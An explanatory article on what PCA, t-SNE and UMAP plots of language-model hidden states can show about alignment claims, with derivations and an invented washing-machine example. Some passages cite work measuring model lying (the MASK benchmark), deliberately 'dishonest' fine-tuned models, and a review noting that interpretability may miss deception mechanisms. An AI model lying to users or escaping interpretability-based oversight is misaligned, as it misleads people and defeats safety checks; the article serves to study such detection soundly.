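# How much 2D projections of hidden states can show about alignment claims

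## Hidden states, two-dimensional plots and the claims they are used to support

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Along the way, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, grouped into long lists, or vectors, called hidden states. A list of four thousand numbers is hard to interpret by eye, so papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, often reduce the hidden state for each text to two numbers and plot it as a dot. If the dots for honest and dishonest answers form two clouds that lie further apart after training than before, a paper may conclude that training changed how the model represents honesty.

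That conclusion combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Readers need some knowledge of what the dots represent, how the figure is made and what its colours mean to separate them.

### From text to hidden state

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer two components add something to the vector at each position. The attention component can draw on the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward component works on each position alone, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, one position goes through this step at layer ℓ:

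$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the model's vector at one layer and one token position. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives from the previous layer. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a large matrix and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

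The model therefore produces its answer to a question from the hidden state at the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text affects the answer only if it moves from the text's positions to the later ones, so it can be present in the model without affecting the answer.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models. The smaller version has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and the larger has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per hidden state. A 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states in the smaller model, or about 13 million numbers, but a plot that shows the prompt as one dot represents it with only two.

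Researchers often think of a concept as a direction in this space along which hidden states shift as the concept becomes more or less present. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) stress that this is a hypothesis and point to features that take more than one dimension to describe.

### Base models, fine-tuning and post-training

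Training adjusts a model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer adds. In the first and by far the largest phase, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the result is called a base model. For Olmo 3, that text was almost six trillion tokens long. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training is the series of stages that turns a base model into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the post-training data for the smaller Olmo 3 model that reasons step by step. The model first learns to imitate about 2.3 million worked examples, then trains on some 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, then goes through reinforcement learning on roughly 105,000 prompts, with rewards for answers that a program can check.

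A "before and after" figure may compare any two stages of training, and "base" doesn't always refer to the same stage. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for models that had already gone through post-training and were about to be fine-tuned further. To save compute, many studies also fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

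### How the typical figure comes about

The recipe varies little from paper to paper:

1. Collect prompts of two kinds, such as harmful and harmless requests.
2. Run each prompt through the model and record one hidden state, at a chosen layer and a chosen token.
3. Apply a projection, meaning any method that assigns each high-dimensional vector a point in the plane. The usual choices are principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep near neighbours near.
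4. Colour each point by the label of its prompt.
5. Do the same with the trained model and print the two pictures side by side.

The second step leaves the most room for choices that the plot doesn't show. *InferAligner* (2024) takes the last token of each prompt, where the reply is about to begin. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) averages over all tokens and colours the points by which of two fine-tuned models produced them, rather than by kind of prompt. Ning and colleagues often drop the first token of a text because its vector can be so long that it hides the structure among the others.

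None of the three projections uses the labels, which are added afterwards as colours. This is a strength of these figures, because if two colours fall into two clouds, the projection was not fitted to separate them. It also means that the clouds may have little to do with the property named in the legend.

### What honesty, harm and grounding mean as labels

An honest person says what they believe, even if the belief is wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts a model as lying when it makes a statement that contradicts its own belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives to neutral questions, provided that answer stays consistent when the questions are repeated. The benchmark builds intent into its test situations rather than checking it case by case, and it leaves out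 lies by omission. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Figures about honesty often use accuracy labels, because correct answers are easy to obtain. Zolfaghari fine-tuned the "honest" model on correct answers to quiz questions and the "dishonest" model on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari calls the result synthetic dishonesty and does not assume that the second model knows its answers are wrong, but a reader who sees only the plot's legend will assume it does.

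In a dataset, harm is a property of a text, and papers differ on which text. *InferAligner* labels the intent of the request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) starts from a fixed list of 330 harmful instructions and uses another model to judge whether the replies are harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) attaches harmfulness tags to the training text itself. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) detects refusal by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and scores harmful content separately. In one multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction. A plot coloured by "refused" therefore shows refusal rather than harm,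 even if the refused prompts and the harmful prompts are largely the same.

Grounding is the extent to which an answer rests on supplied evidence, such as a document or image. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, passes a reply only if the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support. *RankJudge* (2026) labels each claim separately and accepts reasonable inferences from the document. Under both, a grounded answer can be false if the document is wrong, and a correct fact from outside the document counts against the model.

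Judge models often supply these labels, and they make mistakes. When Jacovi and colleagues checked their three judges against human labels, the judges marked between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded replies as grounded, even with the best instructions the team had found for each judge. Mislabelled replies appear as dots of the wrong colour, which blurs a real separation in the plot. If a judge's mistakes vary systematically with something such as reply length, they can also help create a false separation.

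### Five claims, and how each can hold without the next

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A washing machine maker fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions from the manual and to admit when the manual has no answer. Its engineers write 200 prompts, each with a question and one page of the manual. In half of them, the page answers the question. The engineers make a two-dimensional plot of the layer 20 hidden states at the last token, coloured by whether the page answers the question. Before fine-tuning, the two colours mix, and afterwards they form two clouds. The engineers write that fine-tuning taught the model to represent grounding.

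| Claim | What it asserts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The two groups differ | Hidden states differ between pages that answer the question and pages that do not |
| Change | Training altered the difference | The gap is wider after fine-tuning |
| Content | The difference is about the named concept | The gap reflects support from the page, not its layout or length |
| Use | The model acts on the difference | The gap affects whether the model answers or declines |
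| Generality | The finding holds for new inputs | The same is true of other manuals and other customers |

Two tools help to distinguish these claims. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. Researchers fit it on some examples and score it on held-out data, which they did not use to fit the probe or choose the plot. In a causal intervention, researchers change hidden states or weights while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. They might add a direction to the hidden state at one layer, or replace the state with one from another run.

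Suppose the two kinds of page do differ in the hidden states, but fine-tuning did not create the difference. The base model's hidden states already separated them, along a direction that the first plot left out. Fine-tuning changed what the plot displayed and left the gap as it was. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar case. A linear probe for moral content scored 100% at all 25 checkpoints of Olmo 3 that the study examined, from early pretraining to the end of post-training. But fine-tuning rotated the directions that carry this content by about 40 degrees, so a plot on fixed axes could well have looked different. Anyone who claims that fine-tuning changed the separation therefore has to specify whether it changed how well the groups separate or the direction along which they separate.

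Next, suppose the change is real but the claim is wrong about its content. The pages with answers come from the troubleshooting chapter, which is full of numbered steps, and the others come from the warranty terms. Fine-tuning on manuals made the model's hidden states more sensitive to layout, so the clouds moved apart, but "numbered steps" would describe the separation just as well as "grounded". Layout is then a confound, a property that varies with the labelled concept and could explain the separation instead.

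Fine-tuning can produce such a gap even when the training data is unrelated to the concept. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two control models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe told their hidden states apart almost perfectly from the first layer on, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The direction that separated the controls overlapped very little with the one that separated the "honest" and "dishonest" models, which is some evidence that the second direction reflects more than the general effects of fine-tuning. The near-perfect separation alone is not evidence of this, since the controls show it too.

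A model's hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use in its replies. Suppose the engineers match the layouts and the gap remains because the hidden states distinguish pages that support an answer from those that don't. The model might still decline whenever a question contains the word "warranty", because most of its training examples of declining did. If the engineers then erased the gap from the hidden states, the replies would stay the same. Laubrock found something similar with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, probes recovered whether these statements were true with a score at or near the maximum, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect this information. Post-training corrected the answers, so the base models' problem was largely a failure to use the information when replying.

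Finally, the model may use the difference, but only on the kind of text where it was found. Pushing the hidden state along the direction makes the washing-machine model decline to answer, as the engineers hoped. Given a tenancy agreement, the same direction tracks something else, and the model invents clauses. Laubrock deliberately produced this kind of failure by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written German news to the fine-tuning data of a base model. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages. On short chat messages its judgments were reversed, and they tended to follow a probe fitted on news in the base model. The link between the probe and the answers is only a correlation, but it fits the simplest explanation, which is that some traits that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats.

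A probe can fail to generalize, whether or not the model uses the information it detects. Zolfaghari's probes, fitted on one set of questions, still separated the "honest" and "dishonest" models on exam questions from other subjects, with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, but the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of questions from the original set.

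## What a PCA plot keeps and what it leaves out

If the washing machine engineers made their plots with PCA, the two clouds are good evidence that the groups differ after fine-tuning, but the mixed colours in the earlier plot are almost no evidence that the groups were alike before fine-tuning. This imbalance comes from how PCA chooses its axes.

### How PCA chooses its axes

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the method in a few steps. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the hidden states, each a vector of $p$ numbers. Centring comes first: compute the mean vector $\bar{x}$ and subtract it from every state, so that the cloud of points lies around the origin. Then compute the covariance matrix:

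$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

The covariance matrix has $p$ rows and $p$ columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and every other entry measures how much two coordinates vary together.

Now take any direction, written as a vector $a$ of length 1. A state's position along it is $a^{\top}(x_i-\bar{x})$, and the variance of these positions works out as $a^{\top}Sa$. PCA's first axis is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. To find it, maximise

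$$a^{\top}Sa - \lambda(a^{\top}a - 1)$$

where the second term holds the length of $a$ at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Sa = \lambda a$$

A vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides of $Sa = \lambda a$ by $a^{\top}$ gives $a^{\top}Sa = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance along the eigenvector. The first axis, or first principal component, is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. By the same argument, the second axis, which must be perpendicular to the first, is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue.

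Each state becomes a dot with coordinates $a_1^{\top}(x-\bar{x})$ and $a_2^{\top}(x-\bar{x})$. The share of the variance that the plot retains is

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_p}$$

No other plane keeps more of the variance than the one shown in a PCA plot, but even that plane can miss most of it. In one of Jolliffe and Cadima's examples, nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first two components hold over 95% of the variance, so the plot is close to complete. In another, air pressure at 1,008 points on a map, they hold 21% and 13%, so the plot leaves out two thirds of the variance. The two plots could look equally tidy, so readers can tell how much is missing only if the paper reports the percentages.

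The sign of each PCA axis is arbitrary, so clouds that swap sides between a "before" and an "after" picture may not have moved. The engineers' 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, however many coordinates they have. Jolliffe and Cadima note that when coordinates far outnumber points, a sample's components can bear little resemblance to those of the population it came from. Another 200 prompts might therefore have given the engineers different axes.

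### Large coordinates and the first token

PCA ranks directions by variance, so the scale of each coordinate affects the result. Suppose that one of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the others each have a variance of 1. That coordinate holds 71% of the total variance, and the first axis of the plot shows only that coordinate. The usual remedy is to standardise by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, and the one that held 71% of the total now holds 1/4,096. Standardising clearly makes sense when the coordinates have different units, but it changes the analysis. The new components have no direct relation to the old ones, and the percentages of variance they explain are different.

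Whether to standardise is harder to decide for hidden states, which have no units. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates with high variance and means far from zero dominated a common measure of similarity between hidden states. It tested standardising and an older proposal to delete the top principal components, about one for every hundred coordinates. For a state with 4,096 coordinates, that would delete about 40 components, including the two that a PCA plot shows. However, *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), which looked at coordinates with at least five times the average variance, found that some models encode knowledge about a task in a single dimension. Standardising can therefore shrink what a researcher is looking for. Making the figure with and without standardising takes little work, and a result that appears in only one version needs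 an explanation.

A model has massive activations if the largest number in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median, under a common definition cited in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). These extreme values typically occur at the first token of a text, or at another token with little meaning of its own, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the second layer adds the extreme values, the following layers carry them along, and layer 31 adds values of the opposite sign that cancel them. A plot of layer 16 that includes the first token will therefore look very different from a plot of layer 32.

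Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single direction must account for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. If the first token's state is 100 times as long as each of 99 others, that share is at least 10,000/10,099, or about 99%, which leaves at most about 1% for all the other directions in which those 99 tokens differ.

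The theorem applies to uncentred states, but centring hardly helps here, because one outlier among 100 points pulls the mean only a hundredth of the way towards itself. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed the effect in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They also removed the cause in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward component adds to the first token. That token's state then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the hidden states no longer collapsed towards one direction.

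Ning and colleagues found the long first state in LLaMa for nearly every word fragment they put in first position, not just for the special marker that normally opens a text. Besides leaving the first token out, they sometimes rescale every state to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size. They also skip centring, to keep the origin in place. Without centring, the first axis may point mostly from the origin to the mean of the data. All the dots then have similar values on that axis, so one of the plot's two dimensions shows little about how they differ. It isn't always clear from a caption whether the data were centred. Some fields use "SVD" (singular value decomposition) only for the uncentred version, although centred PCA is a singular value decomposition too.

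Most alignment figures avoid the problem of massive activations by plotting only the last token of each prompt, but it can return when a study averages over all tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the state of the token with the massive activation keeps nearly the same length and direction whatever the input. The average over a text of $T$ tokens therefore includes that nearly fixed vector divided by $T$. If the vector's length is 100, it contributes 5 to the average of a 20-token answer and 1 to the average of a 100-token answer. Text length alone then spreads the dots along a line, and if honest answers tend to be shorter than dishonest ones, they will form a separate cluster. This is arithmetic, not a finding about any published figure, but leaving out the first token easily rules out the effect.

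### Why separation counts and overlap does not

If a straight line in a PCA plot has all the honest dots on one side and all the dishonest ones on the other, then some direction in the full space also separates the two groups. This follows because PCA is linear, meaning that each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers minus a constant.

Put the two axes side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, so that a state $x$ lands at the point $z = A^{\top}(x-\bar{x})$. The line in the plot consists of the points where $w^{\top}z = c$, for some vector $w$ and number $c$. Every honest dot has $w^{\top}z > c$ and every dishonest dot has $w^{\top}z < c$. Substituting for $z$ gives

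$$w^{\top}z = (Aw)^{\top}x - (Aw)^{\top}\bar{x}$$

Now let $v = Aw$. Every honest state has $v^{\top}x > c + v^{\top}\bar{x}$, and every dishonest state falls below the same threshold, so $v$ is a direction in the full space that separates the groups. The two axes are perpendicular and have length 1, so projecting onto them can reduce the distance between points but can't increase it. It also follows that $v$ is as long as $w$, so the gap between the groups along $v$ is as wide as the gap in the plot.

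The argument still holds after standardising, although the widths no longer match. If the researchers rescaled each state to length 1, it holds for the rescaled states. It doesn't apply to t-SNE and UMAP, which place points without such a formula.

Finding a direction that separates two groups in the full space is less impressive than it sounds. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 200 points into any two groups, even if a coin flip decided each point's group. Separation in a plane that PCA chose without the labels is more informative. A straight line can divide 200 points in a plane in at most 39,802 ways, while there are about $10^{60}$ ways to assign them to two groups, so coin-flip labels would practically never produce a clean split. If the engineers planned one plot and it separated the groups, the labels almost certainly correlate with something that accounts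 for a lot of the variance, though that may still be the layout of the page. The evidence is also weaker if someone used the labels to pick the axes, or picked the plot from among many.

States that are close together on the plot can be far apart in the full space. Two states land on the same dot whenever the difference between them is perpendicular to both axes, and in a 4,096-dimensional space that leaves 4,094 dimensions in which they can differ. Statisticians have known for decades that this matters in practice. People who wanted to find groups in their data used to keep only the largest components. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for a mixture of two normal distributions that this practice has no general justification, because the larger components don't necessarily hold more of the distance between the groups. In one of Chang's generated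 datasets, the information that separated the groups was in the largest and the smallest components.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, hidden states vary in only three perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, which represent topic, format and honesty. Topic has a variance of 100 and format a variance of 25. Honesty is +1 for honest answers and −1 for dishonest ones, in equal numbers, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is $1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. Training then increases the honesty values to +6 and −6 in magnitude and changes nothing else, which raises the variance to $6^2 + 0.1^2 = 36.01$.

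| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: variance and share | 100 (79.4%) | 100 (62.1%) |
| Format: variance and share | 25 (19.8%) | 25 (15.5%) |
| Honesty: variance and share | 1.01 (0.8%) | 36.01 (22.4%) |
| Axes of the PCA plot | Topic and format | Topic and honesty |
| Distance between the group means | 2 | 12 |
| Errors of a probe on the honesty direction | Practically none | Practically none |

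The first plot retains 99.2% of the variance, enough to reassure most readers, but its two colours mix completely. The second plot has two sharp bands. A linear probe that checks whether the third coordinate is above or below zero was already perfect before training, so anyone who compares the two plots will wrongly conclude that training gave the model a representation of honesty. The probe would make an error only if the noise reached ten standard deviations, which happens less than once in $10^{22}$ cases. The example is realistic, since Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral content was also perfect throughout training.

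The picture also changes far more abruptly than the model does. Honesty takes over the second axis as soon as its variance passes that of format, which happens at about ±5. At ±4.9 the plot looks the same as before training, and at ±5.1 it has two bands. Honesty can even appear without changing at all. If training taught the model one house style and the variance of format fell from 25 to 0.5, honesty would become the second component at its old value of ±1. (All of this assumes a separate PCA for each model; fitting one PCA to both raises other questions.)

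In the example as first set up, the distance between the group means grew from 2 to 12, and honesty's share of the variance rose from a tiny fraction to more than a fifth. Training therefore amplified the honesty signal. It did not make honesty readable, though the plots would look the same if it had.

Amplitude matters more when there is more noise. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the probe would misclassify about 16% of the states at ±1 and almost none at ±6, so the same training would have made honesty much easier to read. Amplitude also matters to later layers, but only relative to the rest of the vector. Sun and colleagues explain that Llama and similar models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before passing it to each component. If the three directions are all centred on zero, the typical length of the state in the example grows from 11.2 to 12.7, so the honesty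 signal that reaches the next component grows about 5.3 times instead of 6. If training had doubled every value in the hidden state, the clouds in the plot would have moved twice as far apart, but the next component would have received exactly the same input.

### Easy and hard features with equal roles

The variances in the worked example are invented, but Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found such imbalances in networks they trained. They gave a small network strings of 32 binary inputs and trained it to compute two independent properties, each with its own output. The easy property was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to compute both without error on held-out data, and the last layer before the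 output served the same function for both.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article for neuroscientists, reports that the easy property nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for around 5%. A PCA plot shows two clusters that match the easy property exactly, and the hard property makes no visible difference. Someone who saw only the plot would think that the network computed just the easy property.

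In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues also tested what happened when they kept only the first two principal components and ran the rest of the network from those. The network still got the easy property right every time, but its answers about the hard one were no better than guessing. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard property.

They then added more easy properties. With one easy property, the dots separated by the hard property along the third component, and each further easy property pushed that separation back one component, to the sixth with four. Plots made with t-SNE did better at first, because t-SNE depends on near neighbours rather than overall variance. The hard property was clearly visible when there were few easy ones, but with four it would have been difficult to notice if the dots had not already been labelled by it. A language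 model represents far more than five properties, and the researchers think some important but complex ones would probably disappear from any typical plot.

In one experiment, a network learned an easy property almost at once, but the variance due to that property kept growing long afterwards. It grew most while the network was getting better at a hard property. PCA plots from before and after that period would show the clusters for the easy property moving apart, even though the network was improving on the hard one.

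Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Properties that a network learns earlier take up more variance, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one. Properties present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the kind of network behind language models, properties that the model had to output earlier tended to take up more variance. But with some optimisers and moderate dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), the hard property took up slightly more variance than the easy one. In one type of image network, shape took up more variance than colour, although the network learned colour faster. Variance therefore isn't a reliable measure of a property's difficulty or of anything else about its role.

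Lampinen and colleagues argue that treating all components alike, regardless of variance, would introduce another large bias because most components are noise. In their small network, all but two directions must be irrelevant to the output. They also partly defend the analyses they criticise. The plot is incomplete, but the easy property that dominates it does affect what the network does.

The difference in variance also has consequences of its own. In the 2024 experiments, the team shifted hidden states along the direction of one property and could flip the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the hard property took a much smaller shift, so a weakly represented property may also be easier to disturb. The team then trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both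 were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. If training on honesty raises its variance, later fine-tuning may draw on honesty more readily, even if a probe could read it all along. In that sense, the second plot in the worked example would show something real, though this extrapolates from small networks.

### Testing the simplified version on new kinds of input

The components in a PCA plot depend on the inputs used to compute them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) examines what happens when the inputs change. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested whether the models could predict the right closing bracket. The models were perfect on familiar bracket patterns,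 almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

The team then simplified the vectors that the second layer's attention component uses to select which earlier tokens to draw on. They computed the main directions of these vectors from 1,000 training strings and ran the model with only those directions. Even with only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, their predictions differed considerably. With eight directions, the simplified model still failed on some strings 11 and 12 levels deep that the original got right. The main directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but missed the finer detail needed for harder cases.

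Friedman and colleagues saw the same pattern in somewhat larger models they trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified and original models agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. There, simplifying one attention unit reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. They found no such gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

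They suggest two explanations. One is that the main directions came from familiar data, so adding new kinds of input might have fixed them. The other is that the model relies on weakly represented features in difficult cases, so more data would not be enough. The second explanation fits the work on easy and hard features, but the study doesn't show which is correct. It also covered only small models and simplified one component at a time. Even if two axes account for everything the engineers' model does with washing machine manuals, the same axes may miss what it relies on with tenancy agreements.

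Later work has extended the concern to sparse autoencoders, which many researchers now use. These networks rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active features, each of which researchers hope to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the networks are trained to minimise squared error, which favours high-variance features much as PCA does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, calls the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A simplified stand-in can give the same outputs as the original by a different route, so it may contain features that the original lacks. In the review's example, researchers search a stand-in for deception mechanisms and find none. This shows only that they could find none in the stand-in, not that the model is safe.

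*The Objective Decides* (2026) compared twelve models that had learned to predict a system with a conserved quantity, on a task that also offered a misleading shortcut. The quantity could be read perfectly from the hidden states of all twelve, but six models relied on the shortcut. Their accuracy fell to 0.14 on new kinds of data, while the six that used the quantity scored 1.00. A score based on swapping hidden states between runs predicted almost exactly which models would fail, with a correlation of 0.97. Plotting more components could not have identified the failing models, because the quantity was already perfectly readable in every model.

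## How t-SNE and UMAP place points and what their clusters mean

The engineers' first PCA plot mixed the two colours, so they may well try t-SNE or UMAP next. Both methods often show groups that the first two principal components leave out, but their clusters are harder to interpret. PCA uses a formula to turn any hidden state into a position on the plot. t-SNE and UMAP start from a rough layout and move the points until neighbours in the plot roughly match neighbours among the hidden states.

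### How t-SNE places points

In t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, the first step converts distances between hidden states into affinities. The affinity of state $x_j$ to state $x_i$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The numerator is a bell curve centred on $x_i$, close to 1 for near points and nearly 0 for distant ones. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities to $x_i$ add up to 1.

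The width $\sigma_i$ of the bell curve differs from point to point. The user sets one number for the whole plot, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width at which each point satisfies

$$2^{H_i}=\text{perplexity},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j}p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. If 30 points had equal affinity to $x_i$ and the rest had none, the perplexity would be 30. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. Points in sparse regions get wider curves than points in dense regions, so all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then combines the affinities in both directions into $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.

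Affinities in the plane follow a different curve. For plot positions $y_i$ and $y_j$,

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve has a heavy tail, so it falls off slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for all the points that can lie moderately far from a given point in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^{10}$, while in a plane the area grows only as $r^2$. An older version of the method used bell curves in both spaces, and the many weak attractions between moderately distant points pulled the points together in the middle. The heavy tail lets such points move much further apart. The bell curve $e^{-d^2}$ falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 2.1, and the heavy-tailed curve does so at 9.9. Some of the white space in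 a t-SNE plot therefore comes from this choice of curve and not from the data.

The algorithm looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss penalizes placing similar states far apart in the plot more heavily than placing dissimilar states close together. The algorithm reduces this loss in small steps, moving a pair closer together if $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and further apart if $p_{ij}$ is smaller. It can stop at an arrangement that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists.

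During the first 250 or so steps, the algorithm also multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, 4 in the original version and 12 in a later one (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021, *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*). This early exaggeration strengthens the attraction between points, so they gather in tight clumps with empty space between them, which makes the later steps easier.

### How UMAP places points

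McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, justify their method with ideas from topology, but the procedure itself is fairly simple. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, set it out step by step. UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each state, 15 by default, and gives each of them a weight:

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

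Here $d$ is the distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. Points outside the $k$ nearest get a weight of 0. UMAP chooses the width $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. It then combines the weight from $x_i$ to $x_j$ and the weight from $x_j$ to $x_i$ into a single weight $\mu_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. In the plane, similarity again falls off slowly with distance.

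In theory, UMAP tries to make the similarity of every pair in the plot equal to $\mu_{ij}$. Each pair attracts with weight $\mu_{ij}$ and repels with weight $1-\mu_{ij}$. Computing the repulsion for every pair would take too long with large data sets, so UMAP samples it. It picks linked pairs in proportion to their weight and pulls them together. For each pull, it also pushes one of the two points away from randomly drawn points, five by default.

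Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what this sampling does on average and found that UMAP optimises something other than its published aim. The repulsion between two points shrinks from $1-\mu_{ij}$ to

$$r_{ij}=\frac{(w_i+w_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $w_i$ is the total weight of point $i$'s links and $m$ is the number of random points per pull. In data on cells of the worm *C. elegans*, $1-\mu_{ij}$ averaged 0.9999, but the repulsion never exceeded 0.0043. The similarity that UMAP really aims for is then

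$$\nu^{*}_{ij}=\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\mu_{ij}+r_{ij}}$$

With 20,000 points and default settings, $r_{ij}$ is about 0.001. A weak link of 0.1 then has a target of 0.99 and a full link of 1 has a target of 0.999, so UMAP's targets place both pairs almost equally close. The targets depend on which points are neighbours and hardly at all on how near those neighbours are. With only 200 points, as in the engineers' case, $r_{ij}$ is about 0.1 and the two targets are 0.51 and 0.91, so they keep more of the information about nearness.

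Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the weights in the worm data, so that the furthest of each cell's neighbours counted most. The picture was much the same, if anything a little tidier. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started it from the correct layout. UMAP still squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line.

Co-written by one of UMAP's inventors, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025) describes t-SNE and UMAP as two settings of the same system of attraction and repulsion. UMAP uses stronger attraction, so its clusters are more compact. If a cluster looks tighter in a UMAP plot than in a t-SNE plot, the difference is therefore not evidence about the hidden states.

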